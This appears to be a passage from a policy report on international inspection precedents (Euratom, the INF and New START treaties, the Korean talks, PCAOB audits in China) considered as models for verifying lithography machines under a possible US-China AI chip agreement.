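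In 2014, Euratom carried out nearly eight inspections per inspector. ABACC carried out 112 inspections in 2024 with 100 listed inspectors, or about one per inspector. The comparison is rough, because inspections vary in length and several people may go on one, but it shows the difference between Euratom's full-time inspectors and ABACC's specialists on loan.

Euratom inspectors may work in their own countries. A German Commission official can inspect a German plant, which ABACC's rules would not allow. According to Södersten, members valued this during the Cold War because some did not want IAEA inspectors, especially Soviet ones, on their territory. Critics called the result self-inspection, which bears on whether other countries believe the findings.

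Sweden's national radiation authority sees Euratom's inspectors as part of the national system, so it decides case by case whether to accompany them. Swedish rules require it to accompany IAEA inspectors, whom it regards as foreign.

Between visits, the inspectors rely on cameras. They review the footage in Luxembourg, and since 2026 an AI tool has helped them. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes how the Commission's scientists developed the tool and inspectors trained it to flag footage in which something relevant may have happened. For one six-month period, it cut the number of events a person had to review from 700 to 11. Cameras could similarly monitor the doors of a fab, since a lithography machine is too big to leave unnoticed. Inspectors would not need footage of the production line, which a chipmaker would be much less willing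 to share.

### The missing pallet at Lingen

The harshest sanction among the cases described here followed an accident. The facts come from the European Commission's decision on the case, *90/413/Euratom* (1990). Advanced Nuclear Fuels made reactor fuel at Lingen, in north-western Germany, and regularly received uranium from its parent company in Richland, Washington state. On 8 May 1990, workers took one box of uranium off a pallet and left the pallet, with three full boxes still on it, beside the storage area for empty containers. Three days later, another employee was preparing 72 empty containers for return to Richland when he noticed labels warning of radioactive material on the pallet's containers. He assumed from their location that the containers were empty and replaced the labels with ones that said so.

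An ordinary lorry took the load to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew it to Seattle. During a routine radiation check on 15 May, staff in Richland found about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium material in containers that should have been empty. The seals showed that nobody had removed any of it. The Lingen company reported this to the Commission's safeguards directorate the next day.

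The Commission heard the company in Brussels in July and accepted that nobody had meant to divert anything. But it considered a warning too mild, because the negligence was serious and someone could have enriched the uranium further. On 1 August it decided to place the company under outside administration for four months. The administrators could see every document and give any instruction to managers and staff, but only on safeguards. Their job was to check the plant's internal rules, change them if necessary and supervise their use. The German government agreed to the appointments in a letter of 15 August, cited in the European Commission's *90/465/Euratom* (1990). The administration began six days after the letter.

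The company sued in October to have the decision annulled. Since an appeal normally suspends a sanction, the Commission asked the Court to enforce it immediately. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted that request on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ended. By then, the company had said it did not object to the administrators staying. It had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 and had never made such a mistake when returning the containers.

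The final judgment came in 1993. The company argued that the export was accidental, the breach was already over and the punishment was excessive. The Court rejected all three arguments. According to Södersten's summary, the Court treated any breach of these rules by a company as serious and did not accept the company's cooperation as a reason to drop the sanction.

The Lingen case is good evidence that a supranational inspectorate can give orders inside a private company, as an international board would if it told SMIC's or Intel's staff how to keep their records. The case is weaker evidence that such a body can detect cheating. A radiation check on another continent found the uranium before the plant's own records or the Commission's inspectors showed it was missing. The company then reported itself, and its government cooperated.

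### The pond at Sellafield

A dispute with Britain tested the Commission's powers over a state. Pond B30 at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, held old spent fuel. British Nuclear Fuels, the state-owned operator, could not account for the contents to the inspectors' satisfaction, and the water was too murky and the radiation too strong for inspectors to check them quickly and accurately. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the pond was thought to hold about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, including some 400 kilograms in sludge. By 2004 the dispute had lasted a decade.

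On 30 March 2004, the Commission sent Britain a directive under Article 82. It said Sellafield's operator had broken the rules on both accounting and inspectors' access, and gave Britain until 1 June to submit an action plan (European Commission, *Nuclear safeguards*, 2004). Britain sent a draft, but the responsible commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, complained of "no clear timetable, no detail" and no money (The Irish Times, *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*). On 3 September the Commission announced that it would take the case to the Court (European Commission, *Nuclear safety at Sellafield*, 2004). A British minister replied in Parliament that his department had not yet received a formal explanation and wanted a cooperative dialogue (Hansard, 2004).

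The procedure then slowed. In October 2005 an Irish minister told the Oireachtas (2005), Ireland's parliament, that the matter was ongoing. The following year Proinsias De Rossa, an Irish member of the European Parliament, criticised the Commission for taking so long to follow through on its court case, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*. The European Commission (2008), reviewing the previous year, recorded only that it was monitoring progress under the directive, so the problem was still unresolved more than three and a half years after the Commission had issued its instruction.

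Part of the explanation is that a court can order a guard to open a gate within three days, but it can't make the water clear or the sludge safe to handle. Britain needed years and a lot of money to fix the pond, and the Commission could do little except keep pressing it. A chipmaker could raise a similar but milder difficulty by arguing that inspectors cannot open a machine without contaminating it and stopping production for weeks. A lithography treaty would need to specify in advance which checks inspectors can make on a running machine, because a legal right of access would not settle that.

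### Warnings for bad bookkeeping

The Commission has dealt with poor records more often than with refusals to let inspectors in. The European Commission's *92/194/Euratom* (1992) was a formal decision over deficient accounts at Dounreay, a British research site whose operator did not dispute the facts. The European Commission's *97/873/Euratom* (1997) was another, against the Spanish fuel company Enusa. In 2006, separately from the dispute about the pond, the Commission warned Sellafield's operator, by then called British Nuclear Group Sellafield, over its accounting. The company went to court, arguing among other things that the Commission had no power to issue such a decision, but dropped the case in 2009.

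In June 2021 the Commission used Article 83 against a Portuguese nuclear research centre, the Campus Tecnológico e Nuclear. According to *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (European Commission, 2021), the centre had failed to submit a correct and complete technical declaration on time and lacked an accounting system that could reliably list all its nuclear material. The Commission issued a warning and gave the centre three months to report on how it had fixed the problems. It would then judge compliance from the report and its own checks.

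None of these cases involved a suspected weapons programme. In each, the Commission was enforcing good record-keeping in peacetime. An inspector who found a lithography machine with an unlisted serial number would need good records to tell a clerical error from a hidden machine.

### The 2025 regulation

The treaty leaves the details of record-keeping to a regulation, which the Commission writes and the Council approves. The latest version, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards*, took effect on 6 July 2025 and replaced rules from 2005. As a regulation, it binds companies without the need for national legislation.

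The main changes concern what companies report and when (European Commission, 2025). Holders of small quantities of nuclear material have lighter duties. Builders of certain complex plants must supply information early enough for the inspectorate to plan its checks during design, an approach called safeguards by design. New templates cover novel reactors and deep underground waste stores. Companies must report electronically, and the definitions now match other EU nuclear law more closely. The Commission's powers to enter, instruct and punish stayed the same, because they come from the treaty.

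Safeguards by design would suit lithography because ASML could build a tamper-evident identity tag and a protected usage counter into a new machine more easily than inspectors could add them in a working fab. Older machines would still need tags added later.

In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), the European Commission explained that its draft regulation would also cover people who held or traded items other than nuclear material, if Euratom's cooperation agreements with other countries applied to those items. The final regulation expressly excludes such items, so even after almost seventy years of practice, Euratom limits these accounting rules to nuclear material, as ABACC does.

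The new rules also show how much influence governments keep. Södersten thought the 2005 regulation had received very little political input. This time the Commission consulted 85 operators and 23 national authorities, and member states' ambassadors debated the draft in private. Pacheco (2024) reported that they mainly discussed the level of inspections. The new rules took effect about a year and a half after the Commission proposed them in December 2023. That pace might be awkward for an inspectorate for chip equipment, because the machines and the ways of upgrading them change faster than reactors do.

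### Two inspectorates, one set of plants

Euratom was already inspecting its members when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required those without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. These states wanted to keep the Euratom system, so most of them signed the treaty but refused to ratify it until they had negotiated how the two inspectorates would work together. They signed the resulting agreement, INFCIRC/193, in 1973, and it took effect in 1977. Its parties today are the IAEA, Euratom and the 26 EU countries without nuclear weapons.

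Companies report to the Commission, which passes the data to the IAEA. The agreement requires the two sets of inspectors to cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication. For years the IAEA's inspectors either observed Euratom's or inspected jointly with them, and the two bodies still duplicated a lot of effort. In 1992 they agreed on a "New Partnership Approach" to share the work better. The IAEA insisted that it was not delegating anything and would have all the information it needed to reach its own conclusions.

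The IAEA later gained wider access through an Additional Protocol, which neither Argentina nor Brazil had when last reported. Euratom's members signed theirs in 1998, and it has applied since 2004. Some members let the Commission collect the extra information for them, while others send part of it directly to the IAEA. In 2010 the IAEA and Euratom agreed that the IAEA would inspect less often in countries where it had found no sign of undeclared activity. Södersten concluded that the IAEA had won its early power struggle with Euratom and now ranked above it, and she doubted that a region with so little risk of proliferation needed both inspectorates.

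The IAEA deals with states, and it depends on the UN Security Council to respond to a breach with sanctions, which the United States and China can each veto. Euratom deals with companies as well as states and can impose penalties itself.

Euratom also treats countries with nuclear weapons differently than the IAEA does. The Commission inspects all civil nuclear material in France, as it did in Britain, and a large part of its safeguards budget went on the spent-fuel reprocessing plants at La Hague and Sellafield. The IAEA, under a separate agreement with France and Euratom, covers only the French facilities designated for it. Two nuclear powers thus accepted compulsory inspections of their civil nuclear industries by a body that neither controlled. This is the most encouraging part of the Euratom precedent for the United States and China, which have opened only selected civil nuclear sites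 to the IAEA, although France and Britain accepted the inspections among allies and kept their military sites out of them.

### What the powers depend on

Wolfgang Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, wrote that nobody had detected a major diversion since 1958 because of the Commission's legal powers. He worked for Euratom, and a simpler explanation is at least as likely. Most members did not want to build a bomb, and the two that did could legally build one outside the safeguards system. The same doubt applies to ABACC's clean record.

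Euratom's powers rest on political conditions that took decades to build. One is that it has many members. In the dispute over the pond, Britain faced a common institution, and the country pressing that institution hardest in public was Ireland, a small neighbour worried about pollution, so Britain could not easily dismiss the complaint as an attack by a rival. In a body with only two members, every complaint against one would please the other. The number of members also affects how votes fall, which is a separate problem for a body of two.

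The members also share a court that both the Commission and those it inspects have reason to respect. It ruled against the Lingen company in 1993 and against the Commission in 2005, when the Commission tried to extend its authority to military installations. A government is more likely to accept intrusive inspectors if it can challenge them in court and sometimes win. The United States and China share no such court and would have to create one or agree on arbitrators whose rulings both would obey.

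EU governments also follow the court's judgments on trade, farming and competition every week, and their own courts apply EU law directly. A government that defied a ruling by blocking Euratom's inspectors would endanger a legal system that its exporters need. Without that wider dependence on EU law, the treaty's paragraph on inspectors would be much weaker, because the Commission relies on national officials to give its inspectors access.

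In return, members at first got American nuclear material without American inspectors. Later, the Commission's checks in Britain and France helped assure suppliers that their conditions were being respected, which mattered when Euratom renewed its agreement with the United States in 1996. A lithography agreement would need a comparable reward. For China, that might be access to new machines and to ASML's maintenance, but American export controls are meant to deny it both.

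Even these conditions do not stop a member from leaving. Euratom's founding treaty had no exit clause, but since the EU's Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, a member can withdraw without giving a reason, under the same article that governs leaving the EU. Britain has left, and its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now runs British safeguards. The IAEA also inspects sites it selects under a voluntary agreement. ONR (2025) counted 31 IAEA inspections in its latest reporting year, at four facilities on two sites.

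Britain left Euratom because it was leaving the EU, and its old quarrel over the pond had little to do with the decision. Södersten thought Britain could legally have stayed in Euratom after leaving the EU, though she advised against it. Tying inspections to a wider union had given Britain more to lose by leaving over an inspection, but it also meant that the Commission lost its right to enter Sellafield when British voters rejected the union for other reasons.

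## What inspections have hostile powers accepted from each other?

In April 2026, Uppsala University held a two-day online meeting where about 60 people searched its database of arms control agreements for lessons about AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) sorts 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015, by who did the inspecting. In treaties between two parties, 95 percent of the mechanisms used the parties' own inspectors and 4.9 percent used an institution's. In treaties with more parties, 47.4 percent used an institution's inspectors.

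On these figures, two rivals normally choose cross-inspection, though the figures count mechanisms, and a treaty has three on average. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data and gives the raw numbers, although it counts 31 agreements, not 33. The 95 percent is 58 of 61 mechanisms, with institutions responsible for the other three. A few American-Soviet missile treaties, each with several kinds of inspection, probably account for many of the 58. ABACC, whose national inspectors report to a joint agency, doesn't fit neatly into either group.

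The count shows what negotiators chose, so it helps in judging what two governments might sign, but not which design works better. It gives a clause that nobody ever used the same weight as one that led to hundreds of inspections, and it may leave out talks that collapsed over inspections. The number of parties also affects the choice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that two states can manage mutual inspections, but that hundreds of such visits among many states would be hard to coordinate. Rivals accept an institution's inspectors when they join a treaty with many parties. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose organisation in The Hague has about 100 inspectors of its own, although it can't give orders to companies as Euratom can.

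One pattern in the data favours institutions, which carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for checking a challenged party but only 21 percent of all mechanisms, according to Chennery and colleagues. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and states may never use a right to challenge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to demand such inspections when a great power backs the suspect. In a lithography treaty, either suspect would itself be a great power.

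### Thirty inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. It also let each country keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, and the Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah. Both teams started on 2 July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

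The Votkinsk plant was still making a legal missile, the SS-25, that closely resembled the banned SS-20. The two had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. The Americans could not enter the plant to see which missile it was making, so they watched the gates day and night, patrolled the perimeter, and could weigh and measure any vehicle that came out. If a shipment was big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, the Soviets had to declare it before it reached the gate. The inspectors could then take an image of the canister's contents and, eight times a year, have a canister opened. In return, the United States offered the Utah plant, which had made rocket motors for a banned American missile until 1987.

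Unlike ABACC and Euratom, which track nuclear material, Votkinsk offers a precedent for monitoring equipment at the factory that makes it. The two governments protected the factory's secrets by keeping the inspectors outside. A lithography treaty could put inspectors at the gates of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment on similar terms. Their job would be harder, because makers ship each lithography machine in many crates, none of which has to look like a machine. Negotiators might have to pick one large part that every machine needs, such as the projection optics, and base the inspection rules on it.

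The inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, relied little on goodwill. Inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them. After receiving a list of proposed resident inspectors, the host had 20 days to reject any of them and 30 days to issue the rest visas valid for at least two years. A US-China treaty could copy the visa clause, since unannounced inspections require inspectors who already hold visas.

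The host's escorts could accompany the inspectors throughout their stay. Resident inspectors needed permission to travel for leisure and could go no more than 50 kilometres from the plant. In a 1992 letter published by the Federation of American Scientists, an American nurse at Votkinsk described 30 people living on about two and a half acres. She wrote that they had to ask a full day ahead to leave and were often refused.

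Inspectors making short visits to other sites had to ask an escort to take photographs. The escort used the inspectors' instant camera and gave each side a print. An inspector and an escort both signed the measurements. Any ambiguity they couldn't resolve on the spot went into a report that both sides signed, and the host could add comments to it. Each government then drew its own conclusion from the report, without a finding from a neutral body.

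The protocol's secrecy clause would be hard to apply to chip factories. Inspectors could not disclose what they had learned without permission from the government that sent them. This suited missile inspections, because each government was supposed to learn what its inspectors saw. At an Intel factory, the same clause would let Beijing learn everything a Chinese inspector noticed about the production line and decide who else could know it.

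### The railcar that nobody scanned

During the first year at Votkinsk, the inspectors dealt with day-to-day problems in regular meetings with their Soviet counterparts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, issues went from the site to the two governments and then to the treaty's Special Verification Commission in Geneva. In December 1989 the governments signed a memorandum that settled the details of equipment and procedures at both plants.

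Under the INF Treaty, the Americans had installed an X-ray system for railcars, called CargoScan, at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to the storage of its magnetic tapes, its operating procedures and its radiation safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked for a scan, but the Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that the system was ready. Both sides then agreed to park the railcar in a building in the American compound, where the inspectors kept it under constant watch.

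It stood there until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced that they were taking it away and would send out more railcars without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left the same day after only manual measurements. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts sent by both governments spent five days at Votkinsk going through the procedures and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without limiting what the Americans could see. CargoScan was working by the end of March.

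Two features of the treaty helped. The Americans had a second way to check a missile when the first one failed, so they could still do some checking during the dispute. The dispute could also move quickly from the gate to people with the authority to settle it. But Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and further arms treaties at the time, and the same procedures might have achieved much less in 1983.

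The resident inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of building a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, and in December 2018 it refused to let Americans inspect the missile, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). The treaty no longer gave the United States a right to demand an inspection. The United States withdrew, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). A limit on lithography machines would need inspection rights that last as long as the limit does.

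### Eighteen visits a year

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and relied on short visits instead of resident inspectors. Each side could make 18 visits a year. Ten of these were short-notice inspections of bases with deployed weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The negotiators settled details as small as the "two rolls of adhesive tape" that inspectors could bring, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

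The short-notice visits worked by sampling. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and the host declared how many warheads sat on each missile at the base. The inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. Since the host could not know which missile they would choose, any false entry risked being discovered. A lithography inspectorate could check for upgrades in the same way. The fab would declare the modules fitted to each of its machines, and the inspectors would choose one machine to examine, which would interrupt production far less than examining them all.

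For nine years the United States and Russia each made every inspection New START allowed. Each made all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, told reporters that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce one about a day later (Air & Space Forces Magazine). *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal survey published for the American Society of International Law, puts the total at 328 inspections by February 2023. Nine years of full quotas would make 324, and the other four could have taken place in the first few weeks of the tenth year, before inspections stopped in March 2020.

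New START inspections stopped by mutual agreement because of the pandemic. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it announced an inspection. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine. Russia replied the next day by exempting all its sites, under a clause that allowed temporary exemptions. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The State Department answered that Russian inspectors could travel, and that the clause covered particular difficulties at particular sites, none of which Russia had named. The Americans seem to have been right about the clause, but nobody could rule on it. A lithography treaty would need to limit how many sites a state can exempt at once, and for how long.

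The United States and Russia could argue about this in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year and had met 19 times. Russia called off the November 2022 session four days before it was due to start, blaming the state of relations with Washington, and refused to set a new date. A tie-breaking rule can't settle a dispute if one side refuses to meet. The exchange of missile flight data also stopped, because the commission had to agree each year on how many launches it would cover.

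In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), before Russia would resume, he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and Britain and France to join arms control talks. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), it withheld data and, in June, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Losing the visas can't have mattered much to Moscow, because it had not announced an inspection since 25 February 2020.

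Satellites and other national intelligence still let the United States roughly estimate Russia's arsenal. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit in 2024, but said it might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The department could not be sure without declarations and inspections. It did not conclude that Russia's non-compliance threatened American security, and a few warheads make little difference between arsenals of this size. A few lithography machines could matter much more, and satellites are worse at counting them than missile silos because the machines are inside fabs.

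In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but did not accept it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that his administration now wants talks that include China as well as Russia. New START had been in force for 15 years, but no inspections took place during almost the last six.

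### The commission that never inspected anything

North and South Korea tried to arrange cross-inspections in 1992 but never carried one out. In a joint declaration that took effect that February, they promised not to make or hold nuclear weapons and to forgo uranium enrichment and reprocessing. They set up a Joint Nuclear Control Commission to work out the inspections. It met 13 times between March 1992 and January 1993, according to NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*.

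The trouble started with Article 4 of the declaration. As reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, it provides for inspections of objects "selected by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides". This wording suggests that each side may choose what it inspects, but the requirement for agreement gives the host a veto.

South Korea tried to remove the veto. *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective* (Cheon, 2015), written in the mid-1990s at a research institute in Seoul, gives the fullest account of the South Korean draft. Each side could visit 56 places a year, 20 of them military bases. Up to 12 visits a year would be special inspections, at places the inspecting side chose alone, on 24 hours' notice and with no right of refusal. South Korean officials called these "inspections with no sanctuaries". North Korea replied that they violated Article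 4, and the article's wording gave that objection some support.

The two sides also disagreed about which sites were equivalent. North Korea offered one site, its nuclear complex at Yongbyon, and in return wanted to inspect every American base in the South to check whether American nuclear weapons had been removed. South Korea insisted on equal numbers, with nuclear sites exchanged for nuclear sites and bases for bases. Its own nuclear plants had been open to the IAEA since 1975, so it saw no reason to open military bases in exchange for access to Yongbyon. Before the commission existed, the South had proposed a trial in which each side would open one airbase and one nuclear site, but the North put off discussing it.

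A lithography negotiation could stall over the same problem. If the United States asked to see SMIC's fabs, China could answer that American AI companies depend mostly on chips made in Taiwan, so a visit to Intel's fabs in Arizona would be a poor exchange. Equal numbers of visits would not resolve that objection, and neither Washington nor Beijing could easily offer access to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

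By the autumn the argument had moved to Team Spirit, the annual military exercise held by the South and the United States. North Korea demanded that they cancel it, and the South said it would do so only after at least one inspection. Neither side gave way. The commission met for the last time on 25 January 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

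Cheon blamed the failure on a lack of trust, the North's resistance to any openness, and both Koreas' limited ability to watch each other from outside. Verification therefore depended on visits, the most intrusive kind of check, which the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted only after years of hotlines, notifications and data exchanges. He thought Seoul should drop its demand for inspections that could not be refused, and the North its demand to inspect all the American bases at once. The United States and China have excellent satellites, but these would help little in counting machines indoors, so the two countries would depend on visits nearly as much as the Koreas did. Cheon's history suggests that they should exchange lists of machines for some time before either tries to inspect them.

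### American inspectors in Chinese audit firms

The best evidence about China comes from finance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. In 2021 it formally determined that the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing it from inspecting firms there. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in 2020, three consecutive years without full access would require the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, to ban trading in the shares of companies that used those auditors, according to an SEC statement carried by CCH. Congress cut the three years to two in December 2022.

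China signed an agreement with the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in August 2022, and inspections began in September. The PCAOB chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government, according to TMTPost. PCAOB staff saw complete audit papers, kept what they needed and interviewed the people who had done the audits.

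Chinese officials were involved in the American audit inspections. When China's securities regulator signed the deal, it said its officials would take part in the interviews. For formal testimony, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the Americans chose the witnesses and sent the regulator a list, and the regulator arranged for them to appear on the dates the Americans had proposed. In December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access. The same arrangement would suit a fab visit, with inspectors choosing the machines and people they want to see and a host ministry arranging access.

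The PCAOB's chair attributed China's agreement to the leverage that Congress had created, Compliance Week reported. She had reason to praise Congress, but her explanation fits the timing, and hundreds of Chinese companies could have lost their American listings if China had refused. China also continued to allow inspections after they had begun to hurt its firms. The board published its first reports on Chinese firms in May 2023, and that November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. This cooperation went much further than the Korean talks, which never produced even a trial visit.

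Each year the PCAOB decides, without a Chinese vote, whether its access is still complete. If it finds that access is incomplete, American law imposes a penalty. A joint commission with two American and two Chinese members would give China half the votes on whether access was complete. But neither government would be likely to sign a lithography treaty that let only the other judge compliance.

The audit inspection agreement is still working in 2026, but US officials are less sure of it. In February the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). He called it "one of the main issues" for the board (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). In October the board's new chair, Demetrios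 Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The American side said that it would not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued full access (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

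### Checks on exported goods

The end-use check is a closer precedent for inspecting factory equipment than the review of audit papers. In these checks, officials from the US Commerce Department visit a foreign buyer to see whether controlled American goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said. In China, the visits rest on an understanding the two governments reached in 2004. China's Ministry of Commerce arranges them and sends its own officials along, so an American officer can't visit a Chinese factory unannounced.

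For years the ministry could delay a visit with few consequences. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that if a host government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would start moving the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to receive American exports. After another 60 days, the department would start moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American technology almost completely. The department put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the same day. By December the ministry had allowed enough checks for the department to remove about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List.

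This precedent is relevant to lithography machines because an officer may have to find a particular piece of equipment in a particular building. But the checks follow American export law, so they would not cover a machine that a Chinese firm built from Chinese parts. The Commerce Department also has less leverage over a company already on the Entity List, as SMIC has been since 2020, because it has less left to take away. It is unclear how freely officers could carry out the checks in 2026.

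### What kept access open, and what closed it

| Inspections | What kept access open | What closed it |
|---|---|---|
| INF factory gates, 1988–2001 | Each side had people at the other's plant | The agreed 13 years ran out |
| New START, 2011–2020 | Equal quotas that both sides used | The pandemic, then the conflict over Ukraine |
| Korean commission, 1992–93 | Access never began | Disputes over sites, refusals and military exercises |
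| PCAOB in China, since 2022 | The threat of a trading ban | Still open |
| End-use checks in China | The threat of losing American goods | Delays by the host ministry, until they became costly |

In these cases, access ended or failed to begin mostly because of events outside the inspections, which no inspection procedure could have prevented. It never ended because an inspector had caught somebody cheating. The worst argument about an inspection itself, over CargoScan, took a month to settle. A supranational inspectorate would have faced the same problem, since its staff would still have needed Russian visas in August 2022.

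Under the missile treaties, each side let inspectors in because it wanted to send its own, and this worked for as long as both wanted to inspect. By 2022 Russia had not requested a visit in more than two years, so when it closed its bases to American inspectors, the United States could retaliate only by refusing visits that Russia was not requesting.

The financial and export cases relied on a penalty that the inspecting government could impose alone. This approach has worked better with China so far, though the audit deal is only four years old and has not been through a crisis as serious as the war in Ukraine. It also works only if the host has something to lose. American export controls already deny China the best lithography machines, so the United States would have to grant something before it could threaten to withdraw it. China would want to be able to impose a comparable penalty on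 the United States before it let American inspectors into SMIC's fabs on those terms.

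## Whose inspectors are believed, and by whom?

An inspector who gains access to a site still has to convince people who weren't there. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. By that definition, governments do the judging, and an inspector's report is one piece of their evidence, so they can dismiss an honest report or welcome a dishonest one.

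An inspector can be independent, meaning free to report what she sees, and still lack legitimacy, which depends on others believing her. Suppose an American inspector finds an unlisted immersion machine at an SMIC fab and reports it accurately. Washington believes her. Beijing points out that she works for the American government. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies hold the shipping records, have to decide whether her word justifies opening them. Although nobody has pressured her, she may convince only the people who already suspected SMIC.

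### The case for sending a rival

Inspectors from a rival country have a strong motive to search thoroughly. Marzo said in 1996 that ABACC's inspectors were proud to represent their country and felt the responsibility, because a bomb programme in the neighbouring country would be very bad for their own. An American engineer searching for hidden Chinese machines would have the same motive, as would a Chinese engineer inspecting a plant in Arizona.

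Each government also trusts the inspectors it sends. A president who has to assure Congress that China is complying would rather quote an American engineer than an official of a supranational inspectorate. This trust helps most when inspectors find no violations. If a Chinese engineer finds nothing wrong at Intel's plant in Arizona, hardliners in Beijing will struggle to accuse her of being too lenient.

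The objection starts from the same motive. An inspector who badly wants to find a violation may report a smudged serial plate as an undeclared machine, or her government may leak the suspicion to a newspaper before the host has had a chance to explain. Her government may also hide a suspicion in exchange for a concession. Washington could keep quiet about an anomaly at an SMIC fab in return for shipments of rare earths. Third countries would then read a clean report without knowing about the trade, whereas an exaggerated charge would at least start a public argument in which the host could answer.

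Marzo said that he had never felt any pressure from Argentina or Brazil to reach particular conclusions at ABACC, and he thought his Argentine colleagues hadn't either. He added that both governments wanted to show the world that they took the arrangement seriously. Like the rest of ABACC's record, his account covers only two governments that had nothing to hide.

### The case for a standing staff

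A standing inspectorate changes whom the inspector answers to. If the inspectorate pays her, promotes her and can dismiss her, her home government has less to offer her or threaten her with. Article 100 of the UN Charter bars UN staff from seeking or taking instructions from any government, and bars governments from trying to influence them. Euratom's inspectors are in a similar position, as career officials of the European Commission. ABACC pays its permanent officers well for the same reason, but borrows its inspectors.

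How much this protects her depends on what happens when the job ends. An engineer on a three-year contract will need work afterwards, probably in the American or Chinese chip industry, and a company she has embarrassed is unlikely to hire her. A lithography inspectorate would have to offer permanent or near-permanent posts to get the full benefit of employing its own inspectors.

Even then, staff from two hostile states might stay loyal to their own countries. A Chinese official who signs a finding against SMIC still has a family in China, whoever pays her salary. Or the staff might avoid conflict by watering down their reports, for example by writing "incomplete documentation" when American and Chinese colleagues can't agree to write "undeclared machine."

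International inspectorates usually guard against national bias by hiring from many countries, which is hard for a body with two members. The two members could recruit from elsewhere, but they would first have to agree on which countries counted as neutral, and most people who know these machines well work in the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan or South Korea.

### Experts on loan in Iraq

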